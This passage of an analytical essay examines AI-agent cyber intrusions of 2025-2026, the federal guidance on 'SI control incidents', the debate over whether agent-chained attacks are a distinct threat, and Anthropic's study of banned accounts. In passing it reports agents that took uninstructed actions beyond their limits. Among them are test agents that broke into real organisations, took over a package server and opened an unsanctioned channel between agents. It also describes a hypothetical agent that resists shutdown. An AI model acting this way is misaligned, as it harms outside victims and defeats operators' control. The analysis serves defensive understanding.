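In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for such cases. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

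NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed. The 2025 espionage campaign would not be a control incident either, because Claude was doing what its operators wanted.

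The definition doesn't mention motive, so it can cover incidents that have no adversary. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the company had told Claude to attack something without saying what was off limits. They count as control incidents only if a test against a fictional company implicitly forbids attacks on real ones, which seems a fair reading.

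The ten practices fall under five headings:

- Prepare: set up technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring systems.
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

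Several of the detailed recommendations address problems that occurred in the summer. Developers should tell agents exactly what a task covers, which Anthropic's instructions did not do. They should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, which might have prevented OpenAI's message board, and expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. The practice on recovery applies to OpenAI's decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that the package server had been taken over.

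In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Besides the practice on affected parties, the agencies recommend that developers create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But they wrote the playbook mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so victims depend on the developer to follow voluntary advice and to notice the incident. The victims in Anthropic's case learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic reviewed its records.

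A victim can use ordinary guidance on responding to cyberattacks. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists an update to that guidance as future work. NIST also plans to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, but a library or statistics agency that an agent breaks into while looking for a file may not belong to any of these groups.

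## Whether chaining stages makes a distinct threat

A skilled person could have carried out nearly every step that AI agents took in the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, and most of the methods were old. If such attacks are a distinct threat, it must be because one agent carries the results of each stage into the next. Those who see a distinct threat make four main claims: one operator can attack more organisations, defenders have less time to respond, attackers need less skill, and an attack can adapt where a fixed script would stop. Refuting one of these claims may not refute the others.

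### More targets for each operator

Suppose a person working by hand needs H hours to attack one organisation, and an agent takes over a share a of those hours. The person now spends (1 − a)H hours on each target and can handle 1/(1 − a) times as many targets in the same time. That is 5 times as many if the agent takes over 80 percent of the hours, and 10 times as many at 90 percent. The multiple rises fastest over the last few percent, reaching 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

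The formula requires the share of human hours that AI saves, but Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign describes tactical work. For example, an intrusion might involve 90 routine tasks of 6 minutes each and 10 difficult ones of 66 minutes each, such as deciding which files are worth stealing. By hand, it would take 20 hours. An agent that did all the routine tasks would do 90 percent of the tasks but save only 9 hours, or 45 percent. Its operator could handle about 1.8 times as many targets, not 10 times as many.

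The formula also leaves out the work that an agent creates. If checking the agent's findings takes the operator a share c of the original hours, the multiplier falls to 1/(1 − a + c). If an agent replaces 90 percent of the operator's original hours but checking its findings adds back 10 percent, the multiplier is 5. If the agent did all the original work, the multiplier would be 1/c, or 10, and only less checking could raise it further. Criminals who will take any victim can exceed this limit by skipping most of the checking.

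The evidence for this claim is fairly good for attempted intrusions and weaker for successful ones. Over the 11 days of Vapor Panda's campaign, an operator working eight hours a day would have had about 26 minutes for each of the roughly 200 targets, which is too little to explore a company's network by hand. But dividing the same hours among only the nine confirmed intrusions gives nearly ten hours each, and a skilled person with ordinary tools might manage an intrusion in that time.

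People also have work to do after a break-in. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims, and a spy agency has to decide how to use what it stole. If an attacker runs one attack framework against 200 organisations, it may leave similar traces in many of them, so one victim that publishes its findings can warn the rest.

Attacks that take less of an operator's time may matter most to organisations that attackers used to ignore. If the operator's time per target falls by 90 percent, an organisation that would yield a tenth as much becomes worth attacking. Small organisations were already being attacked, though. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases that the security firm handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Just over half of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer, though that may partly reflect who buys Sophos' services.

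### Less time for defenders

A defender prevents the damage by detecting and containing an intrusion before the attacker can get from foothold to damage. IBM (2026) argues that faster attacks raise losses because victims have less time to detect, confirm and contain them.

Several companies publish figures for one or both sides of this comparison. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time from the first compromise to the first lateral movement. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures the time from initial access to data theft. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that the headline figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions.

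Defenders' usual measure is dwell time, the time between an attacker getting in and being noticed. Sophos publishes it for its own cases, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives it for cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. IBM instead surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered a security incident, according to Alston Privacy (2026), and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the times from that survey.

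| What the figure measures | Time | Cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compromise to first lateral movement, average | 29 minutes | Criminal intrusions, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| Initial access to data theft, fastest quarter | 72 minutes | More than 750 incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 | Palo Alto Networks |
| Start of attack to data theft, typical case | 79 hours | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Sophos |
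| Dwell time, median | 3 days | The same 661 cases | Sophos |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | Investigations in 2025 | Kutscher |
| Dwell time for espionage, median | 122 days | Investigations in 2025 | Kutscher |
| Time to identify a breach, average | 183 days | Survey, March 2025 to February 2026 | SecureWorld |
| Further time to contain it, average | 64 days | The same survey | SecureWorld |

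Comparing 72 minutes with IBM's total of 247 days would exaggerate the gap, because the first figure describes the fastest quarter of one firm's cases and the second is a survey average that a few very long breaches can raise. Comparing attackers and defenders within one set of cases is safer. In Sophos' data, the theft came about 79 hours into the attack and only 1.87 hours before detection, so the typical defender was not far behind.

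A faster attacker might widen that gap, depending on what triggers detection. If the theft itself sets off the alarm, a faster attacker is also noticed sooner, and the defender is still about two hours late. If detection waits until an analyst arrives in the morning, an attacker who finishes overnight gains a great deal. Attackers seem to count on analysts being away, since Sophos found that they deployed 88 percent of ransomware outside business hours.

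Speed also changes the outcome for only some organisations. One that takes two weeks to notice an intrusion is already too slow to stop a person who needs three days, so an agent that needs an hour makes little difference. One whose software isolates a suspicious machine within minutes may stop both. A faster attacker matters most to organisations in between. A security team that can detect and contain an intrusion in four hours would stop an attacker who needs 79 hours but not one who needs 72 minutes.

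So far, agents don't seem to be the main reason attackers have become faster. Average breakout time had already fallen from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). Palo Alto Networks links the latest acceleration to AI, but its cases end in September 2025, the month Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

Kutscher describes an even sharper change that can be explained without AI. The median time a criminal group took to pass its access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software in advance. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations.

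The agent-run intrusions of 2026 were not the fastest on record either. DIVD's attacker took 12 minutes to gain full control of a system. A criminal group that deceives people over the phone once stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, according to CrowdStrike's August threat-hunting report (CrowdStrike, 2026). An agent's advantage may be that it can keep up a fast pace all night against many organisations at once.

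### Less skill needed

A report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, supports the claim about skill. According to Legis1's summary, agents let attackers do work that normally takes a team of skilled hackers, such as analysing target systems, writing exploit code and searching through stolen data. Less skilled criminals could therefore run large attacks.

Chaining matters here because beginners need more than individual techniques. A chatbot can explain a step, but the user has to know which step to ask about and whether the last one worked. An agent also makes those judgements. Even Sophos, which is sceptical of much of the excitement over AI, accepts that AI opens attacks to less skilled people. It also named orchestration as a promising direction for attackers in 2026.

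Before AI agents, criminals could already pay for skills they lacked. The five ransomware brands that Sophos saw most often all operate as services for other criminals. Criminals can also buy access. Kutscher reports that 30 percent of ransomware operations in 2025 began from an earlier compromise, twice the share of the year before. An agent may be a cheaper alternative to these suppliers, and it takes no share of the ransom.

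It is unclear from the known cases how much agents help beginners, because investigators rarely know how skilled an attacker already was. A controlled trial in which beginners attacked the same test network with and without an agent would measure the effect much better. On present evidence, the claim about beginners is the least certain of the four.

### Adapting where a script would stop

Worms are a serious objection to the claim that scale and speed make agents new. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers connected to the internet within a day or so. In the formula, a worm replaces all human hours of work after its release, so its author's time doesn't limit the number of victims.

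Linking attack stages is not enough to make a threat new, because some worms have already done it. NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017, collected passwords from machines it infected and used them to log in to others.

But NotPetya's developers had worked out the links between stages in advance. A developer can add branches to a script, but the number of paths grows quickly. An intrusion with ten decision points and three possible results at each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible paths. General rules can cover many paths at once, but the developer still has to foresee each kind of situation. An agent can respond to something nobody foresaw, such as an error message from an unfamiliar program. Li and Zhu describe this, for both attackers and defenders, as a move from fixed rules to goals, with agents changing their strategy as they get feedback.

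Some malware now falls between a script and an agent. Kutscher mentions two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models at runtime to evade detection. A third program, QUIETVAULT, looks for AI tools already on the victim's machine and gives them prepared instructions to search for configuration files. These programs use a model's flexibility for one task, but their developers still decide the overall sequence.

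Fixing a single weakness helps a defender less when the attacker can adapt. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and patched machines were safe from that route. An agent that finds one route closed can look for another, as Vapor Panda's agents did. It is less clear how often this succeeds. Claude never got past the login page in Monterrey, and a good script might have done much of the work in the cloud theft that Google investigated.

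Human intruders can adapt their plans to each network, often better than AI agents can, but each person can attend closely to only a few networks at a time. A worm can reach thousands of networks but cannot change its plan for any of them. AI agents can, to some extent, both adapt and reach many networks, and this combination is the best reason to call their attacks a distinct threat.

An extreme version would be a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, a hypothetical system that could run a campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It would match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months, find its own computing power, and survive attempts to shut it down. If its operators lost control, it would become an independent attacker. No known intrusion comes close to this. Vapor Panda's agents depended on a person for targets and some of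 the keys, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### The case that little has changed

Much of the evidence against a distinct threat comes from companies that investigate intrusions. Sophos found that attackers used the same tools and techniques as in earlier years. It could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the target promptly reported. John Shier, the study's lead author, says in the company's announcement (Sophos, 2026) that AI is "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers". Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI" and traces most successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures.

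The failures are familiar, and defenders would need to correct them whether or not attackers used AI. In 59 percent of Sophos' cases, the victim lacked properly configured multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Where investigators could confirm which software flaw an attacker had used, the maker had issued a warning or fix a median of 322 days earlier. Palo Alto Networks found that wrong settings or gaps in security coverage contributed materially to more than 90 percent of its incidents.

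This is a good answer to anyone who thinks agents have made ordinary security measures obsolete, but not to the claim about targets. Agents are good at exploiting old weaknesses, so the more common those weaknesses are, the more an attacker gains from being able to try more organisations.

The sceptical figures also cover a period before ARTEX was available. Sophos's single verified case is a minimum, because the company says it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. IBM, by contrast, reports that AI-driven attacks rose by 56 percent and added about $1 million to the cost of a breach. But its discussion of these attacks ranges from persuasive phishing to automated reconnaissance, so the increase is weak evidence of how many attackers chained stages together.

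Newer figures on software flaws look very different from Sophos' 322 days. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike looked at flaws with a public proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit a flaw. It found that 88 percent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. But Sophos counts flaws that led to incidents it investigated, while CrowdStrike counts exploitation more broadly, including some testing. After one Linux flaw became public, about 94 percent of the first day's events looked like tests of the published code.

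CrowdStrike says the rush to exploit new flaws began before the most advanced AI models appeared, although it expects those models to speed it up. Comparisons with its earlier threat-hunting reports are also unreliable. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition also counted automated attacks.

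Sceptics also point out that agents are error-prone and noisy. Sophos expects that greater speed and volume will give defenders more chances to notice an attack, especially when the attacker is unskilled. This objection applies mainly to the claim about time, because a noisy attacker can be fast and still get caught early. But defenders have to be monitoring their systems to notice the attack. Palo Alto Networks often found evidence of an attack in the victim's logs afterwards, but during the attack the security team had to piece it together from several unconnected sources. In some of Sophos' cases, firewalls kept their logs for only 24 hours by default.

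Legitimate AI agents also make malicious behaviour harder to pick out. CrowdStrike finds that AI agents now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does.

Another objection accepts the danger but disputes that it depends on autonomy. DeBolt (2026), president of the threat intelligence vendor Intel 471, argues in the sponsored article *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* that an agent changes the economics of an attack as soon as it makes one part faster, cheaper or easier. The argument is right about harm, since the attackers in Ireland shut down a health service without an AI agent.

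Chaining stages saves the time an operator spends between steps, which speeding up the individual steps cannot do. Suppose an attack has 12 steps that software performs almost instantly, and the operator needs 10 minutes to read each result and start the next step. The operator spends two hours on each target. If an agent runs the steps in sequence at the same speed and stops only twice for a 10-minute review, the operator spends 20 minutes on each target and can handle six times as many.

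### Whether defenders gain as much

Probably the best answer to the claim about time is that defenders have the same kind of tools. Software can isolate a machine at any hour, just as it can attack one. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations that used AI and automation for security identified and contained breaches 65 days faster and saved $1.93 million per breach. Those organisations probably also had better staff and bigger budgets, so the tools may explain only part of the difference. Even with that improvement, identifying and containing a breach still takes months on average, which is far too slow to stop an attacker who needs hours.

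Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker can use the one success from an agent that fails nine times in ten, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's servers causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and two colleagues from the US Army Cyber Institute argue that the 2025 campaign turned autonomous attack from a research capability into an operational threat. They add that the technical reliability, the trust between people and agents, and the rules needed for responsible use are all underdeveloped. A criminal can attack without much trust or any rules, but a hospital or an army needs both before it lets an agent act on its network.

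Policy researchers who take the threat seriously worry about the period before defences catch up. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the newest models leave little time to fix weaknesses in American defences. It reports that, by most assessments, China already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for Carnegie Europe, calls on the EU to monitor autonomous attacks in real time, invest in AI defences and rely less on American models.

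Agents could eventually help defenders more than attackers. A software company can use them to find a flaw before attackers do, and one fix can then protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each organisation separately. A bank with a large security team may install the fix within days, but a small water utility may have nobody responsible for installing it.

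## A year of banned accounts mapped to attack techniques

Companies that investigate intrusions can see what an attacker did to a network, but they often cannot tell whether a person or a model chose the steps. An AI developer can read what attackers asked its model to do, though it may never learn what happened to the victims.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques and scored how concerning each case was. They concluded that an attacker's skill and range of techniques are weak indicators of danger, and that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly be those whose scaffolds let a model link attack stages by itself. Their data support the first conclusion better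 than the second, which rests mainly on one case.

### From an account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, picked out the behaviours in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. Nearly all the observations matched entries in the Enterprise matrix, and about 1 percent matched entries in the matrix for mobile phones.

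The 832 accounts average about 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these figures are so close, each observation probably records whether an account used a technique, not how many times. If so, an account that stole passwords from fifty machines would have the same entry as one that stole them from a single machine.

Anthropic counted both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had Claude carry it out as an agent, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security breaches that drew on most of the same accounts. The technique counts therefore don't separate AI-assisted attacks from autonomous ones. They also don't record the order of the steps.

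Guru and colleagues write that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK's existing categories. This is not evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the researchers made the observations by matching behaviour to those categories. They do not report testing how often a second analyst would have chosen the same techniques.

Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for this kind of activity, and the researchers kept only the ones with enough detail to analyse. Long-running, busy accounts leave more detail, so the sample probably underrepresents people who asked for one malicious script and left. The researchers call each account an "actor", although one person can open several accounts and a group can share one.

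### How ARiES scores an account

To rank the accounts, Anthropic developed the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's harmful intent is, how skilled the user seems, what threat intelligence exists on them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
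- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model can enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, and direct access for other programs, earn the most points because they can automate actions.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the real-world effects of the user's behaviour. It combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful use, with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement.

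"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution to the attack, rather than the usual weakness in the victim's systems. The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Anthropic also scores individual techniques and displays them in an interactive version of the ATT&CK matrix called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of them fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to find the cases that most deserve defenders' attention, without letting one missing or unclear part hide the others. In one of their two examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, a user with obvious malicious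 intent builds working malware that has no known victims yet.

The table applies both methods to three invented accounts. The product method divides each part by its maximum, multiplies the resulting fractions together, and multiplies the result by 100.

| Invented account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware developer with no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
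| Beginner who makes a spreading exploit by accident | 0 | 33 | 25 | 58 | 0 |
| Extortionist with a few small victims | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 | 20 |

Multiplication would put the malware developer at the bottom of the list, but addition gives the developer 58 points, well above the real accounts' average of 46.8. An investigator would then look at the case early enough to prevent an attack.

Few real accounts would have a part worth exactly zero. Impact includes potential consequences, so the developer would probably earn a few points for having working malware. But a product stays low when any part is small. With 3 points for impact, the developer's product would be only 7, while the sum would be 61.

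Addition can give very different accounts the same total. A criminal with victims and a beginner who had an accident could both score 58, even though they need different responses.

Guru and colleagues describe ARiES scores as measures of "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is". The scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and a user can score highly without completing one. The scores therefore do not fully support the Help Net Security headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

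The score is also an imperfect measure of uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it. A skilled spy with clear intent could get up to 35 points for Threat even if the model provided no uplift.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and far fewer used it for the later stages.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
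|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which was central to the 2025 espionage campaign. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7 percent of all observations. Active Directory, cloud systems and other common targets in large company networks also came up in requests less often than their importance in real attacks would suggest.

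Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find. Another possible explanation is that some users never got into a network, perhaps because Anthropic banned them first, and so had no lateral movement to ask about. To measure how often attackers rely on AI for lateral movement, researchers would need to know how many of the 832 reached that stage.

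The researchers found a small shift towards the later stages of an attack. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9 percent between the first and second halves of the year, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 percent. Phishing fell by 8.6 percent, and developing tools such as malware fell by 12 percent. It is unclear whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 100 accounts had used account discovery in the first half, a relative rise of 8.9 percent would mean about nine more, which could easily be chance. The researchers write that the most common techniques changed little, and the median was 16 techniques in both halves.

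### Why more accounts counted as medium risk

The most widely repeated finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. A change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance if the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, but its cause is harder to determine.

Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of its 793 accounts, at most seven, as high or critical. The rise is therefore mostly a shift from low to medium risk and is not evidence that highly dangerous users became more common.

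A modest change in scores could also produce the whole rise if many accounts were close to the boundary between the two tiers. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average score would increase the share above a fixed boundary from 33.5 to 56.1 percent.

Guru and colleagues write that the growth was concentrated among users who applied AI to the most harmful activities, such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords. Lateral movement alone could not account for six points of growth. The 54 accounts that used it scored about 10 points higher than the others. If the two halves were equal in size, then even with all 54 accounts in the second half, they would make up 13 percent of it and raise its average by only about 1.3 points.

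The researchers acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the increase. According to Verizon, Anthropic's ratings drew partly on how many times its detectors had flagged an account, so a more sensitive detector could raise a user's score even if the user's behaviour stayed the same. Vulnerability also depends on what the model can do, so the same request could score higher when sent to a more capable Claude model. That higher score would reflect a real increase in risk, but one caused by the model's capabilities rather than by bolder attackers.

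A fairer comparison would apply the final version of the detectors to samples from both halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues do not report one. The comparison may become harder because Anthropic is adjusting its detection to catch more of the techniques that go with high ARiES scores. If that works, later samples will contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers' behavior does not change.

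### Skill and breadth as warning signs

Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill, choice of tools and number of different techniques were weak predictors of risk, although analysts often judge attackers by all three.

The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. This comparison left the skill grade out of the score, because skill would otherwise have correlated with a total that contained it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the relationship accounts for, about 8 percent. The correlation between risk and the number of techniques was 0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users applied about 16 techniques on average and the most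 skilled about 20.

Removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and hardly changed the ranking of the rest, so the skill grade alone did not put those six at the top. However, the two rankings were bound to be similar because they share every other part of the score.

The true correlation between skill and risk may be stronger than the observed 0.28, because Claude had to guess each user's skill from prompts and tool use, and measurement errors weaken correlations. If the measurements of skill and risk each had a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 percent of their variation reflected real differences, the true correlation would be about 0.47 (0.28 divided by 0.6). Skill would then account for only about 22 percent of the variation in risk. The 0.6 is hypothetical, since Anthropic has not published reliability figures.

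Claude's grade also combined the operator's skill with the expertise that the task required. These are easy to separate when a person works alone, but when a beginner gives a short instruction and the model does the expert work, the grade may overstate the beginner's skill by including some of the model's ability.

The selection of accounts probably weakened the correlation too. The sample includes only users who were caught and banned, so it leaves out harmless beginners and experts who avoided detection. Including both groups might well show a closer link between skill and danger.

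Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been the sign of a well-resourced operation. The comparison is uneven because ATT&CK's page on a known group lists techniques the group used in attacks, while an account's 16 techniques can include some for which Claude only wrote code that nobody ran.

About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk between users who had only the chat interface, only direct programming access or only the coding tools. The lack of a difference is puzzling because ARiES gives extra points for Claude Code and programming access. Either those points are few, or the chat users gained more points elsewhere. Anthropic has not published how it divides the points within each part of the score, so outsiders cannot tell which.

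Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, nearly 10 above the overall mean. Several related techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole sample, including stealing stored passwords, logging in with valid accounts and leaving a web shell (a script that lets an intruder run commands on a web server).

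This result follows partly from how the score is defined. Moving through a victim's network takes more expertise than writing a phishing email, which raises the skill grade. It also makes serious consequences more likely, which raises Impact. The finding still helps Anthropic decide which accounts to examine first, but it is weak evidence that using AI for lateral movement makes someone dangerous.

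### GTG-1002 and the maximum score

Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, but GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. The researchers name no other account with that score and call the group the highest-risk actor they have observed.

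They attribute the difference to orchestration, because the group's scaffold let Claude link the attack stages with little human input.

The comparison is good evidence, even without relying on ARiES, that counting techniques is a bad way to measure danger. Anthropic had confirmed successful intrusions by GTG-1002, yet the technique count ranks the group below some low-risk accounts. Its thirty techniques were nearly twice the median, but that number would not have drawn attention to it above all others.

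The score of 100 is much weaker evidence that orchestration made the group dangerous. The maximums for the three parts of ARiES (Threat, Vulnerability and Impact) add up to 100, so GTG-1002 earned full marks on all of them. Threat covers intent and technical skill, so a skilled state-sponsored group with clear aims would have scored highly on it with or without an agent. If the same group had broken into the same organisations by hand, used Claude only to write some of its tools, and received the full 35 points for Threat and 15 each for Vulnerability and Impact, it would have scored 65, still well above the average.

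GTG-1002 is also weak evidence that skill no longer matters. It made the most autonomous use of Claude in the study but also received the highest possible marks for skill, so the case cannot show what a beginner would achieve with the same scaffold.

The conclusion is also partly circular. Up to 35 points depend on the model's contribution and on whether the interface can automate actions, and Impact includes consequences that investigators attribute to AI's involvement. A user who hands a live operation to Claude Code earns many of these points by definition, so finding such a user at the top of the list partly reflects how Anthropic designed the score. Guru and colleagues checked for this problem with the skill score by removing it from the total, but they do not report the same check for the model's contribution.

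Anthropic could avoid the problem if it ranked cases by an outcome that has nothing to do with AI, such as the number of organisations breached, and then tested whether autonomous chaining predicts that outcome. It would need many cases of chaining, and the study describes only one in detail. It would also need to know what happened to the victims, which developers usually don't.

### Attackers outside the sample

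Anthropic's records cover only people who used Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. It concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

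Events later in 2026 fit that concern. ARTEX appeared about four months after the study period ended, and attackers often ran it with DeepSeek models, whose use Anthropic cannot monitor. A repeat of the study might therefore miss the users who matter most. Their absence would not affect the comparison between GTG-1002 and other accounts, but it means the 6.5 percent figure for lateral movement cannot be applied to attackers in general.

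### What Verizon did with the data

Verizon received an earlier version of the dataset, which covered 793 accounts with a median of 15 techniques per account. Some users sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon used the data to examine whether attackers wanted AI help with unusual techniques or common ones.

For every technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted the malicious programs listed in ATT&CK that already performed it. The median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved a technique with one program or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect is "currently operational", because it automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The test could find techniques that are rare within ATT&CK but not wholly new ones, because Anthropic had sorted all the activity into ATT&CK's existing categories.

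Verizon also compared the accounts with its own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In the account data, 44 percent of the observations about getting into a network concerned phishing and 32 percent concerned the exploitation of software flaws. In the breach data, phishing was the way in for about 16 percent of breaches, the same as the year before, while exploitation of software flaws became the most common way in, at 31 percent. Verizon suggests that AI may be helping less experienced groups write better in English or another target language without making their phishing emails more successful against organisations.

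These comparisons are only a rough test of how important the AI data is. Verizon's breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they overlap with the accounts for about eight months. A share can also stay constant while the number of attacks grows, and Verizon does not count fraud against individuals, where better-written messages may have helped criminals more. The rise in exploited flaws may have had little to do with AI.

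Verizon agrees with Guru and colleagues that the more novel cases involve chaining stages or letting an agent make decisions about targets. This agreement is not independent support, because Guru and Klein were Verizon's research partners for the analysis and the evidence came from Anthropic.

Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the same accounts. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary by a security practitioner (jcmunera, 2026), advises organisations to stop treating AI as a separate category of threat and to address AI-enabled attacks through the ATT&CK techniques they use. Guru and colleagues think a list of techniques leaves out what made their most dangerous case dangerous, and they want MITRE to extend ATT&CK.

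The commentary's advice suits most of the accounts, since 99 percent were low or medium risk and nearly all of the techniques were well known. An organisation can follow it with little disadvantage when deciding which weaknesses to fix, but it is less helpful for planning a response, because a list of techniques does not show how much time a security team has between steps of an attack. According to TechRadar, Sophos researcher Tim Mitchell said there was "nothing new to defend against" in the 2025 campaign, but that defenders had much less time to spot and stop the attack.

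### The cases that followed

Guru and colleagues predicted that more attackers would use AI inside victims' networks and that scaffolds would become the main difference between attackers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) offers some evidence on these predictions. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it overlaps with the last months of the account study. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or orchestrated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

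That is consistent with the prediction, and these cases show that more than one group now works this way. But Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of malicious users do.

In the September report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift directly by asking how much AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. This comes closer than ARiES to measuring what AI adds, but it requires estimating what the same attackers would have done without AI.

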